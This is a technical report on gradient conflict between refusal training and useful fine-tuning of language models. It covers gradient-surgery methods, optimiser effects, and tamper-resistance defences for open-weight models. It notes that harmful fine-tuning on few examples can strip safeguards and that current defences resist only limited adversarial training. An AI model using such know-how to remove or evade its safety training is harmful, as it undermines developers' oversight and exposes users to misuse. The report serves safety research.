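# Gradient conflict between safety training and useful fine-tuning

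## Background: two training goals that share one set of weights

Gradient conflict occurs when a small change to a model improves it on one training goal but makes it worse on another. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train each model both to do useful work, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions, and to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Both kinds of training change the same stored numbers, called weights. If they change the weights in opposite directions, safety training makes the model less useful, and later training for usefulness can undo the safety training.

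### Weights, losses and gradients

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this for each new token. The function's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that it multiplies with its input and intermediate results. Training searches for good values for these weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them.

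That search uses a score called a loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, so lower is better. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on that token is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if someone increased that weight slightly and left the others alone. Taken together, the entries form an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights, and the arrow points in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

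$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $g$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The training program then computes a new gradient on new examples and updates the weights again, often many thousands of times.

### Fine-tuning, refusals and open weights

Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text. This model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning continues training it by gradient descent on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual first stage, instruction fine-tuning, as training only on questions paired with good answers. Later stages compare whole responses and push the model towards the better ones.

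Refusal training works the same way, but each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the desired answer. It can need only a few examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 100 to protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning on a customer's data.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs a lot of memory. Many experiments on gradient conflict use low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, so that the new matrix is $W + BA$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), together they hold about 197,000. In experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized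 datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the thin matrices. The gradient in a LoRA run has entries only for $A$ and $B$, so the angle between two such gradients can differ from the angle over all the weights.

Distance in weight space is a poor guide to behaviour, since some weights hardly affect the output and others affect it greatly. Researchers therefore also measure how far the outputs have moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution $P$ and a new one $Q$ it is

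$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.04 if fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 80% and 20%, and about 0.37 if it changes them to 50% each.

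KL divergence partly predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, but studies disagree on how well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured it on the new task and found that it explained about 71% of the variation in how much language models forgot of their older skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and describes cases where a larger divergence did not lead to more forgetting. KL divergence can also serve as a loss. Yi and colleagues use it to penalise drift from the original safe model's outputs on harmful prompts, and the gradient of that penalty is their safety gradient.

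All of this becomes harder to control once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on any data and run it without supervision. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the techniques developers use to make such models resist misuse.

### What the angle between two gradients means

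Four terms from geometry are enough to follow the research. The inner product of two arrows, written $\langle a, b\rangle$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Arrows at a right angle have a cosine of zero and are called orthogonal. The projection of one arrow onto another is the part of the first that lies along the line through the second.

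A model with only two weights can be drawn as a point on a map, where the first weight is the distance east and the second is the distance north. Each point has two heights, one for the safety loss and one for the task loss. At the model's current position, the safety gradient is (3, 0), so the safety loss rises fastest due east. The task gradient is (−1, 2), so the task loss rises fastest to the north and a little to the west. The inner product of the two gradients is −3, and their cosine is about −0.45.

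Gradient descent on the task goes the other way, south and a little east. With a learning rate of 0.01, the task loss falls by about 0.05, but the safety loss rises by about 0.03 because of the eastward part of the step.

The projection of the task gradient onto the safety gradient is (−1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the safety gradient. A step against this new gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged and still lowers the task loss by 0.04. The correction therefore loses a fifth of the progress on the task. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Methods known as gradient surgery apply corrections of this kind during training.

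The same reasoning holds for any number of weights. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the landscape as a flat slope near the current point, gives

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \langle g_{\text{safe}}, \Delta\rangle$$

A step of gradient descent on the task is $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$. Putting that in gives

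$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{task}}\rangle$$

If the inner product is negative, the last term adds to the safety loss. The inner product is the same in either order, so a safety step with the same learning rate raises the task loss by the same amount.

The expansion is accurate only for small steps because it ignores curvature, which can dominate when steps are long or training goes on for a while. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient, so the real step is not exactly $-\eta g$. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. It points out that conflict does no harm by itself, because a small enough step along the average of two conflicting gradients still lowers the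 sum of the two losses.

In this report, a gradient is always the gradient of a loss that a training run would lower. It points in the direction that increases the loss, so the update moves the opposite way. The safety loss falls as the model refuses more harmful requests. The harmful fine-tuning loss falls as the model complies with them or picks up dangerous knowledge. Under this convention, a negative inner product between two gradients means conflict, and a positive one means agreement. The same is true for two weight updates, because both signs flip, but comparing a gradient with an update reverses the meaning.

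### Three comparisons that share a name

Different papers on "gradient conflict" compare different pairs of gradients. These papers use three pairs in total, and a result about one pair may not hold for the others.

| Comparison | Gradients | Setting | Troublesome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety and capability | A developer trains a model to be safer | Conflict: safety training erodes general ability |
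| B | Task and safety | Someone fine-tunes a model that is already safe | Conflict: useful training erodes refusals |
| C | Harmful fine-tuning and task | A developer protects an open-weight model against tampering | Agreement: blocking harmful training blocks useful training |

**Comparison A** concerns the alignment tax, the useful capability that a model loses by being made safer. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They treat gradient interference as one of several sources of the tax, along with the choice of data and poorly calibrated refusals. A model that refuses too many harmless questions scores worse on a test even if it has lost no ability, so a measured tax is not in itself evidence of gradient conflict.

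A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflict, because the inner product is a sum over all the weights, and conflict in one part can cancel against agreement in another. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu, traces most of the lost general ability to updates of a small group of attention heads where the conflict is strong. Attention heads are the small units in a language model that pass information between positions in the text.

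Developers can usually trade some safety for some ability, so a single tax figure gives little information about the choices open to them. Training many models with different settings and plotting safety against ability gives a fuller picture. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which neither can improve without the other getting worse. Shenfeld and colleagues used dozens of training runs to plot similar fronts for new skills against old ones. A model that falls short of the front has less safety or ability than it could have had, because of the method that produced it.

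**Comparison B** concerns what happens when a customer or another developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a particular job. The usual measure of lost refusals is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower ASR is safer. The ASR depends on the test requests and on the judge that scores the replies. For example, Yi and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a second model to flag the unsafe replies, which produced a "harmful score" that is close to an ASR.

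Their gradient measurements show how easily comparison B, between a useful task and safety, can be confused with a comparison between harmful fine-tuning and safety. The cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 when the customer's data were entirely harmless and −0.16 when the data were entirely harmful. Only the first figure belongs to comparison B. In the second case, conflict is almost a matter of definition, because one loss rewards compliance and the other rewards refusal. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between user and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is compatible with an average cosine near zero, since many single steps can fall on either side of the average. A lack of conflict also doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning weakens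 them even on the examples chosen for low conflict.

**Comparison C** belongs to tamper-resistant training, which tries to keep an open-weight model's safeguards in place when others fine-tune it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, describes several, including TAR and Booster. TAR simulates an attacker during safety training by fine-tuning the model for several steps on harmful data, then adjusts the starting weights so that the safety loss stays low even after the attack. Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss that a single harmful step would bring. To first order, that drop grows with the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. These defences have had limited success so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors,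 cites evidence that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

A defence of this kind should preserve the model's benign trainability, meaning how well and how fast others can still fine-tune it on harmless tasks. This is easier if the harmful gradient and the task gradient point in opposing directions, because the defence can then resist every step that lowers the harmful loss without hindering the task. When the gradients agree, a step that teaches the useful task also lowers the harmful loss, so a defence that blocks harmful training also blocks much of the useful training.

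Comparison C can show a problem even when comparison B shows none. On the two-weight map, suppose the safety gradient is still (3, 0), the task gradient is (0, 2) and the harmful gradient is (−1, 2). The task and safety gradients are orthogonal, so useful fine-tuning does no first-order damage to refusals. The harmful and safety gradients conflict, as expected. But the harmful and task gradients have a cosine of 0.89, so a defence that blocked all movement along the harmful direction would remove 80% of the first-order progress on the task.

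It would be better to block only the part of the harmful gradient that opposes safety. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can do this because it controls every update. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because the attacker runs the training and has no reason to remove that part. Any protection therefore has to be built into the weights or the structure of the published model.

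A defence could also be selective without relying on gradient direction. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a safeguard that separates harmful from safe training examples by the internal activity they produce in the model, and stops the harmful ones from contributing gradients. It can work even where the two gradients point the same way, as long as it recognises the harmful examples. Any it misses train the model as usual.

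## How multi-objective optimisation handles conflicting gradients

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics for improving several quantities at once when improving one may worsen another. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers adapted its methods to deep neural networks, mainly to train a single vision or robotics model on many tasks. Safety researchers later borrowed these methods, as in SafeGrad, and their versions have the same gaps in their guarantees as the originals.

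### Pareto stationarity

To prove that a model lies on the Pareto front, a developer would have to rule out every other setting of its weights, which is hopeless for a model of any size. Gradients allow a weaker, local test. A point is Pareto-stationary if no direction of travel lowers all the losses to first order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, use an equivalent definition, that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

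$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i = 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

With two losses, this happens only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero.

Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, but Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that other points may be too. If fine-tuning settles in a poor local minimum of the task loss, the task gradient is zero there, so the point is Pareto-stationary whatever the safety gradient is, even if another model is better on both losses. According to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), if all the losses are convex, with no separate valleys, the points that a standard stationarity-seeking method converges to are on the front, at least in the weak sense that no other point improves every loss at once. The losses of language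 models are not convex, so a guarantee of Pareto stationarity is much weaker than a guarantee of the best available trade-off.

### A weighted sum of losses

The oldest approach multiplies each loss by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and runs ordinary gradient descent on the total. If the coefficients are positive, any model that minimises the total is on the Pareto front, because a model with a lower value on one loss and equal values on the rest would have a lower total. A partial converse holds for convex losses, where every point on the front minimises the total for some choice of coefficients. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result. Without convexity, gradient descent may stop at a stationary point that does not minimise the total, but that point is still Pareto-stationary.

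At a new position on the two-weight map, the task gradient is $g_t = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6, so they conflict. Their plain sum is (0.4, 0.8), which has an inner product of 0.4 with each of them, so a step against the sum lowers both losses. The conflict still slows progress on both goals. With a learning rate of 0.01, each loss falls by 0.004, compared with 0.01 if the developer had trained on that loss alone.

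This qualifies a common view. Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, write that a step along the sum of two conflicting gradients will most likely have an undesirable outcome, with little improvement on either task or improvement on one at the other's expense. Whether one loss actually rises depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their angle $\phi$. A small step against the plain sum lowers both losses whenever

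$$\frac{\text{length of the shorter gradient}}{\text{length of the longer gradient}} > -\cos\phi$$

If the task gradient is three times as long, $g_t = (3, 0)$, and nothing else changes, the cosine is still −0.6 but the ratio of lengths falls to a third. The sum is (2.4, 0.8), and a step against it lowers the task loss by 0.072 and raises the safety loss by 0.008. Fine-tuning a safe model could easily produce this imbalance, because a model that already refuses reliably has little safety loss left to reduce, while a new task can have a steep loss.

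The developer can fix this by changing the coefficient. Multiplying the safety loss by 3 makes the combined gradient (1.2, 2.4), and a step at the same learning rate then lowers the task loss by 0.036 and the safety loss by 0.012. At this position, any multiplier between 1.8 and 5 lowers both losses. But the suitable range moves during training, so a developer with fixed coefficients has to find a good compromise by trial and error.

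### The minimum-norm method

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks, recomputes the coefficients at every step. Of all the weighted averages of the gradients, it takes the shortest. On the map, this means drawing both gradients from the same starting point, joining their tips with a straight line and finding the point on that line nearest to the start. For two losses the answer has a closed form:

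$$d = \alpha\, g_t + (1-\alpha)\, g_s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle g_s - g_t,\; g_s\rangle}{\|g_s - g_t\|^2}$$

with $\alpha$ cut off at 0 and 1. For the unequal pair, $\alpha$ is about 0.21 and $d$ is about (0.14, 0.64). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.42, so both losses fall by about 0.004.

Désidéri proved that the shortest average is either zero, in which case the point is Pareto-stationary, or a direction that improves every task. The proof does not establish which Pareto-stationary point the method reaches, and that can depend on where training began. The method also gives more weight to the loss with the smaller gradient. In the example, progress on the task drops to about 6% of what the plain sum achieved. This makes MGDA awkward for fine-tuning a model whose safety loss is already at its minimum. If the safety gradient were exactly zero, the shortest average would also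 be zero, and MGDA would stop before the model had learned anything about the task.

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each loss, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Sener and Koltun found a version that needs less computation and works on the internal representation the tasks share. But it requires separate output layers for each task, whereas an ordinary language model uses the same output layers for refusals and mathematics.

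### PCGrad

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the method that Yu and colleagues introduced under the name gradient surgery. If two gradients have a non-negative inner product, PCGrad simply adds them. If they conflict, it first subtracts from each gradient its projection onto the other:

$$g_t' = g_t - \frac{\langle g_t, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s, \qquad g_s' = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_t\rangle}{\|g_t\|^2}\, g_t$$

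For the unequal pair, the corrected task gradient is (1.92, 1.44) and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8), which add up to (1.92, 2.24). A step against this sum lowers the task loss by 0.058 and the safety loss by 0.006. With two losses, each always falls by $1-\cos^2\phi$ times as much as it would from training on it alone, here 64%, so both fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

With three or more losses, PCGrad removes conflicts one at a time in random order, and removing one can bring back another. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) note in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* that the final direction may therefore still conflict with some of the original gradients.

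The main convergence theorem shows that, for two convex losses and sufficiently short steps relative to the curvature of their sum, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the sum or at a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1). The latter point is Pareto-stationary and can be far from the minimum. An appendix extends the analysis to non-convex losses, for which PCGrad reaches either exact opposition or a nearly stationary point of the sum. It also covers more than two convex losses, provided that the corrected gradient stays within 60 degrees of the sum of the original gradients, and a simple form of momentum for strongly convex losses. Yu and colleagues argue that training on small random batches makes exact opposition unlikely in practice.

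### CAGrad

Liu and colleagues objected that MGDA and PCGrad can both stop anywhere on the Pareto set. In a test with two weights and five starting points, plain gradient descent got stuck twice. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto set, but stopped in different places depending on where they began. Their own method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the direction that does most for the worst-off loss:

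$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the search may move from the average gradient. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as $c$ grows without limit, its direction approaches MGDA's. For the unequal pair and $c = 0.5$, CAGrad gives about (0.82, 0.91), which lowers the task loss by 0.025 and the safety loss by 0.002. When $c$ is below about 0.32, no direction in the search region lowers both losses, and the safety loss still rises.

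Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss when $c$ is below 1 and the steps are short enough. The theorem does not require convexity and, unlike MGDA's guarantee, concerns an objective that the developer chose. But plain gradient descent also moves toward stationary points of the same average. CAGrad changes the route and perhaps which of those points training reaches. If the model with the lowest average loss is one where some safety was lost for a better task score, nothing in CAGrad's objective steers training away from that model.

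The table compares the rules on the unequal pair, with a learning rate of 0.01 and first-order changes only.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Safety coefficient ÷ task coefficient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2.40, 0.80) | 1.0 | −0.072 | +0.008 |
| Sum with safety loss × 3 | (1.20, 2.40) | 3.0 | −0.036 | −0.012 |
| MGDA | (0.14, 0.64) | 3.9 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
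| PCGrad | (1.92, 2.24) | 2.3 | −0.058 | −0.006 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.82, 0.91) | 2.3 | −0.025 | −0.002 |

The update in every row is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, so surgery on them amounts to setting the ratio between their weights. All three specialised methods use a ratio within the range from 1.8 to 5. PCGrad and the plain sum both lower the total loss by 0.064, but PCGrad divides that drop differently between the two losses.

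### When conflict does damage

Yu and colleagues think gradient conflict seriously harms training only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss landscape curves sharply upwards along the step. They call the combination of these three conditions the "tragic triad".

Curvature can change the result for the equal pair, whose plain sum lowered both losses. If the safety loss has a second derivative $h$ in the direction of the step, it changes by about $-0.4\eta + 0.4h\eta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, this change is zero at $h = 100$. Above that, the safety loss rises even though the inner product of its gradient with the update predicted a decrease. When curvature is high, inner products can therefore understate the harm to the weaker loss and overstate the gain on the stronger one.

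A second theorem in the PCGrad paper turns the triad into sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to reach a lower total loss than one plain step. The cosine must satisfy

$$\cos\phi \le -\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

and both the curvature and the learning rate must be large enough. If the gradients have equal lengths, the right-hand side is −1, and no angle short of exact opposition qualifies. At a length ratio of three to one it is −0.6.

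Yu and colleagues checked the conditions during the first 100 iterations of training a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and rose. Among the steps with conflict, the condition on angle and length held most of the time until the arm began to learn the second task, then held less often. This fits the theory, but two robot tasks are weak evidence about language models. Safety researchers can't tell whether a training step would do any harm from a negative cosine reported without gradient lengths or curvature.

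### Does surgery beat a tuned weighted sum?

In early tests on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the gradient surgery method PCGrad solved all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% in a set of fifty, while a standard shared model learned fewer than half of either set. Two papers from 2022 argued that such comparisons had been unfair to the simpler approach.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the simplest baseline, an unweighted sum of the losses, with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods on three image benchmarks and the Meta-World robot tasks. They trained the baseline with standard single-task techniques, such as early stopping, a penalty on large weights and, for the robot tasks, better reward scaling. No specialised method consistently beat it. PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower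 than the baseline on a face dataset with 40 attributes to predict, and it took more than a week on the fifty robot tasks, compared with about 15 hours for the baseline.

Kurin and colleagues suspect that gradient surgery helped in earlier studies by limiting overfitting. When they removed the usual regularisation, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought most of those losses close to their minimum, so conflict was evidently not stopping the model from fitting the data. The model overfitted instead, and the specialised methods delayed this in much the same way as a penalty on large weights. Yu and colleagues had also noticed, on an indoor-scene dataset, that PCGrad seemed to regularise training without speeding it up. Kurin and colleagues call this a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

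Xin and colleagues tested whether the specialised methods reach trade-offs that a weighted sum can't. They trained models to translate English into two languages, first French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The trade-offs reached by MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all lay on the curve produced by this sweep. In most runs the specialised methods' coefficients hardly changed during training, so the methods were in effect weighted sums with untuned coefficients. When Romanian, with only about 610,000 training examples, replaced Chinese, a sampling split near 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did worse.

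Xin and colleagues also report two findings relevant to any paper that claims a gain from gradient surgery. Searching for the learning rate on a coarse grid produced six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a new method can look better because its grid happened to suit it. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same training time for a deeper model, with 187 million parameters instead of 120 million, improved the whole trade-off curve.

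Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proving that weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front. A weighted sum can't reach a point that sits in a dent in the front. For example, suppose model A has a task loss of 0 and a safety loss of 10, model B has 6 and 6, and model C has 10 and 0. None of them is worse than another on both losses, so all three are on the front. But minimising a weighted average of the two losses never selects B, because B always scores 6 and either A or C scores 5 or less, whatever the weights.

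Hu and colleagues showed that such unreachable points exist even in a simple two-layer linear network that is too narrow to fit all its tasks at once. They also tested this on data from a robot arm, predicting three torques through a single shared unit. Across 100,000 random choices of coefficients, the solutions from weighted sums clustered near points that favoured one or two of the torques, while MGDA found a balanced solution between these clusters.

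It is less clear how much this matters for safety and usefulness. The proof covers only linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer unit than there are tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the trade-off disappears and every weighted sum finds the single best point. Hu and colleagues also proved that weighted sums reach the whole front of a one-unit network if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no pair is negatively correlated. Such a flip always exists for two tasks, so in their model weighted sums of one safety loss and one task loss would reach the whole front. With two losses, a deep network's front could still have points that weighted sums can't reach, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

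Hu and colleagues also suggest a way around the dents: picking one of two trained models at random for each input. Choosing between A and C with equal probability gives an expected loss of 5 on each goal, which is better than B. A developer who needs refusals to be dependable might still prefer B. Hu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, which they call highly valuable, but they argue that the convex theory behind those experiments can't explain why weighted sums work so well on modern networks.

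Recent work has not settled the matter, and some of it has begun to combine the two approaches. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps a weighted sum but guides its choice of coefficients with measurements from the surgery literature, such as the cosine between gradients and the similarity of their lengths. For language models, the newest paper supporting surgery is *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on several domains at once. It reports that the frequency and strength of conflict vary considerably between the network's modules. It therefore applies PCGrad's projection within each module, on the grounds that a single projection for the whole model can be too conservative.

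*From Trainability Diagnostics to Optimization Claims* (2026) studied programs that adjust a quantum circuit to reach a low energy. It found that resolving conflicts between the terms of the objective changed the diagnostic measurements without a matching improvement in the energy. The same could happen with a safety method that is judged by the cosines between gradients. On present evidence, a developer with one safety loss and one task loss should first try a handful of coefficients for weighting them, and a paper that claims a benefit from gradient surgery should show that it beats the best of those coefficients.

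### The angle depends on the optimiser

All the guarantees described so far assume that the model moves directly against the combined gradient. Adam breaks that assumption in two ways. It averages each gradient with earlier ones, by default keeping 90% of the old average at each step, and it divides each coordinate by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these rescalings, then without the averaging the first-order change in the safety loss is

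$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, D\, g_{\text{task}}\rangle$$

Adam's rescaling in effect changes the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles in weight space. Two gradients that are orthogonal under the ordinary metric may therefore not be orthogonal under Adam's.

In the running example, PCGrad's corrected task gradient, (1.92, 1.44), is orthogonal to the safety gradient, (−0.6, 0.8). If gradients for the second weight have recently been three times as large as those for the first, Adam shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of three relative to the first, which gives (1.92, 0.48). The inner product with the safety gradient is now −0.77, so the step raises the safety loss. The same rescaling turns PCGrad's complete update into (1.92, 0.75), and a step that would have lowered the safety loss now raises it. If the first weight had the larger gradients instead, the rescaling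 would have helped safety.

*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) gives exact conditions under which an optimiser keeps a conflict-free direction conflict-free. Multiplying the whole gradient by one positive number always preserves this property, so plain gradient descent does too. Rescaling coordinates separately may not, and momentum or weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) can add a component that conflicts. The paper's experiments used physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation and have separate losses for the equation and its boundary conditions. Starting from directions constructed to be conflict-free, the optimiser's proposed step conflicted with at least one loss 86.3% of the time in the worst setting.

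The remedy is to correct the step after the optimiser has computed it. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* projects the step back onto the set of directions that raise no loss, and reports errors up to 98.2% lower in individual settings. Hattler and colleagues use a simpler filter on the same kind of network. They drop every coordinate in which Adam's step and the conflict-free direction have opposite signs, then enlarge the rest to compensate. On three equations, this cut the error by 19% to 28% compared with applying gradient surgery before Adam. The filter only ensures that the step agrees with the combined direction, so the step can still conflict with an individual loss.

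These results slightly reopen the earlier dispute, because Xin and colleagues ran every method through Adam, which may have undone some of the gradient surgery before it reached the weights. It is unknown whether correcting the final step would have changed their conclusion, and gains on small physics networks may not carry over to language models.

The choice of optimiser also affects gradient conflict. Adam can rescale each coordinate but cannot rotate the gradient towards a direction that suits both losses. SOAP, a newer optimiser, first switches to axes that line up better with the curvature, then rescales along them. In *PINND* (2026), a study of networks that model semiconductor devices, training with Adam had to be split into two stages because the equations conflicted, while SOAP could train everything jointly. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*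 (2026) compared the two optimisers on a model that must keep files small and images accurate. Agreement scores for the two goals were negative under Adam and high under SOAP.

Using the cosine between raw gradients to measure conflict assumes that the optimiser is plain gradient descent. A researcher can predict how a real fine-tuning step will affect refusals by taking the inner product of the safety gradient and the change the optimiser is about to make to the weights. A positive value indicates that the step will harm refusals.

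## Direct measurements of the angle between safety and task gradients

A researcher can measure the angle between safety and task gradients in a few lines of code, by computing the gradient of the loss on each set of examples and taking the cosine between the two. Most published figures come from raw gradients, so they leave out the optimiser's rescaling. They also depend on the choice of loss, data, weights and moment in training, and studies differ on all of these.

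### What goes into a measurement

The usual safety loss is the negative log-probability of a written refusal to a harmful prompt. Yi and colleagues instead use the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning starts, the model is identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is also zero, so it has no defined angle to the task gradient. After one small step on the task, a second step in the same direction would move the model further from the original. The cosine between the KL and task gradients is therefore negative, or at best zero, whatever the task is. With a loss based on written refusals, the cosine has no such built-in sign. The cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found with harmless data suggests that the effect was small in their runs, but a slightly negative cosine from a KL loss is weak evidence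 of a real conflict between safety and the task.

A study's data determine which comparison it makes. CAST (Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning), the method in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, uses only harmful prompts to represent safety. It represents capability with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so it makes comparison A, safety against existing capability. Replacing MMLU with a customer's own training data would make it comparison B.

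A full gradient for an 8-billion-weight model has 8 billion entries, and comparing hundreds of such gradients takes a great deal of memory. So researchers often compare gradients for only one weight matrix, or one type of matrix, and the result may not hold for the rest of the model.

Batch size matters more than one might expect. The gradient from a single example is the average gradient plus noise peculiar to that example, and independent noise pulls the cosine towards zero. If $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the squared lengths of the noise in the safety and task gradients, relative to the squared lengths of their averages, then batches of $B$ examples give roughly

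$$\cos_B \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1 + r_s/B)(1 + r_t/B)}}$$

If both ratios are 9 and the true cosine is −0.5, the measured cosine would be about −0.05 for single examples and about −0.46 for batches of 100. Small batches can therefore give a cosine near zero even when the average gradients conflict strongly.

Finally, the angle changes as the model trains, so measurements that cover different stages of training are not interchangeable. CAST measures it once, before safety training begins. *NeuronGuard* counts conflicting steps during fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues found that the cosine stayed negative throughout training when a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

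### How large is a large cosine?

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper often point in roughly the same or opposite directions, but in a space with millions of dimensions they almost never do. If we rotate the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, and the second arrow has length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/n$. The cosine between two random arrows is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size.

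Two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. That is about 0.0002 for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, which has 26,214,400 weights, and about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. For the matrix, a cosine of 0.02 is about a hundred times the typical chance value.

This baseline is too low, though, because real gradients heavily favour some directions, and two gradients that share a few of these will have larger cosines by chance. If gradients spread evenly over only 100 directions, the typical cosine between two unrelated gradients is 0.1, however many weights the model has, so a cosine of 0.02 could easily arise by chance. A better control is the cosine between gradients from unrelated harmless tasks on the same model, computed with the same batch size.

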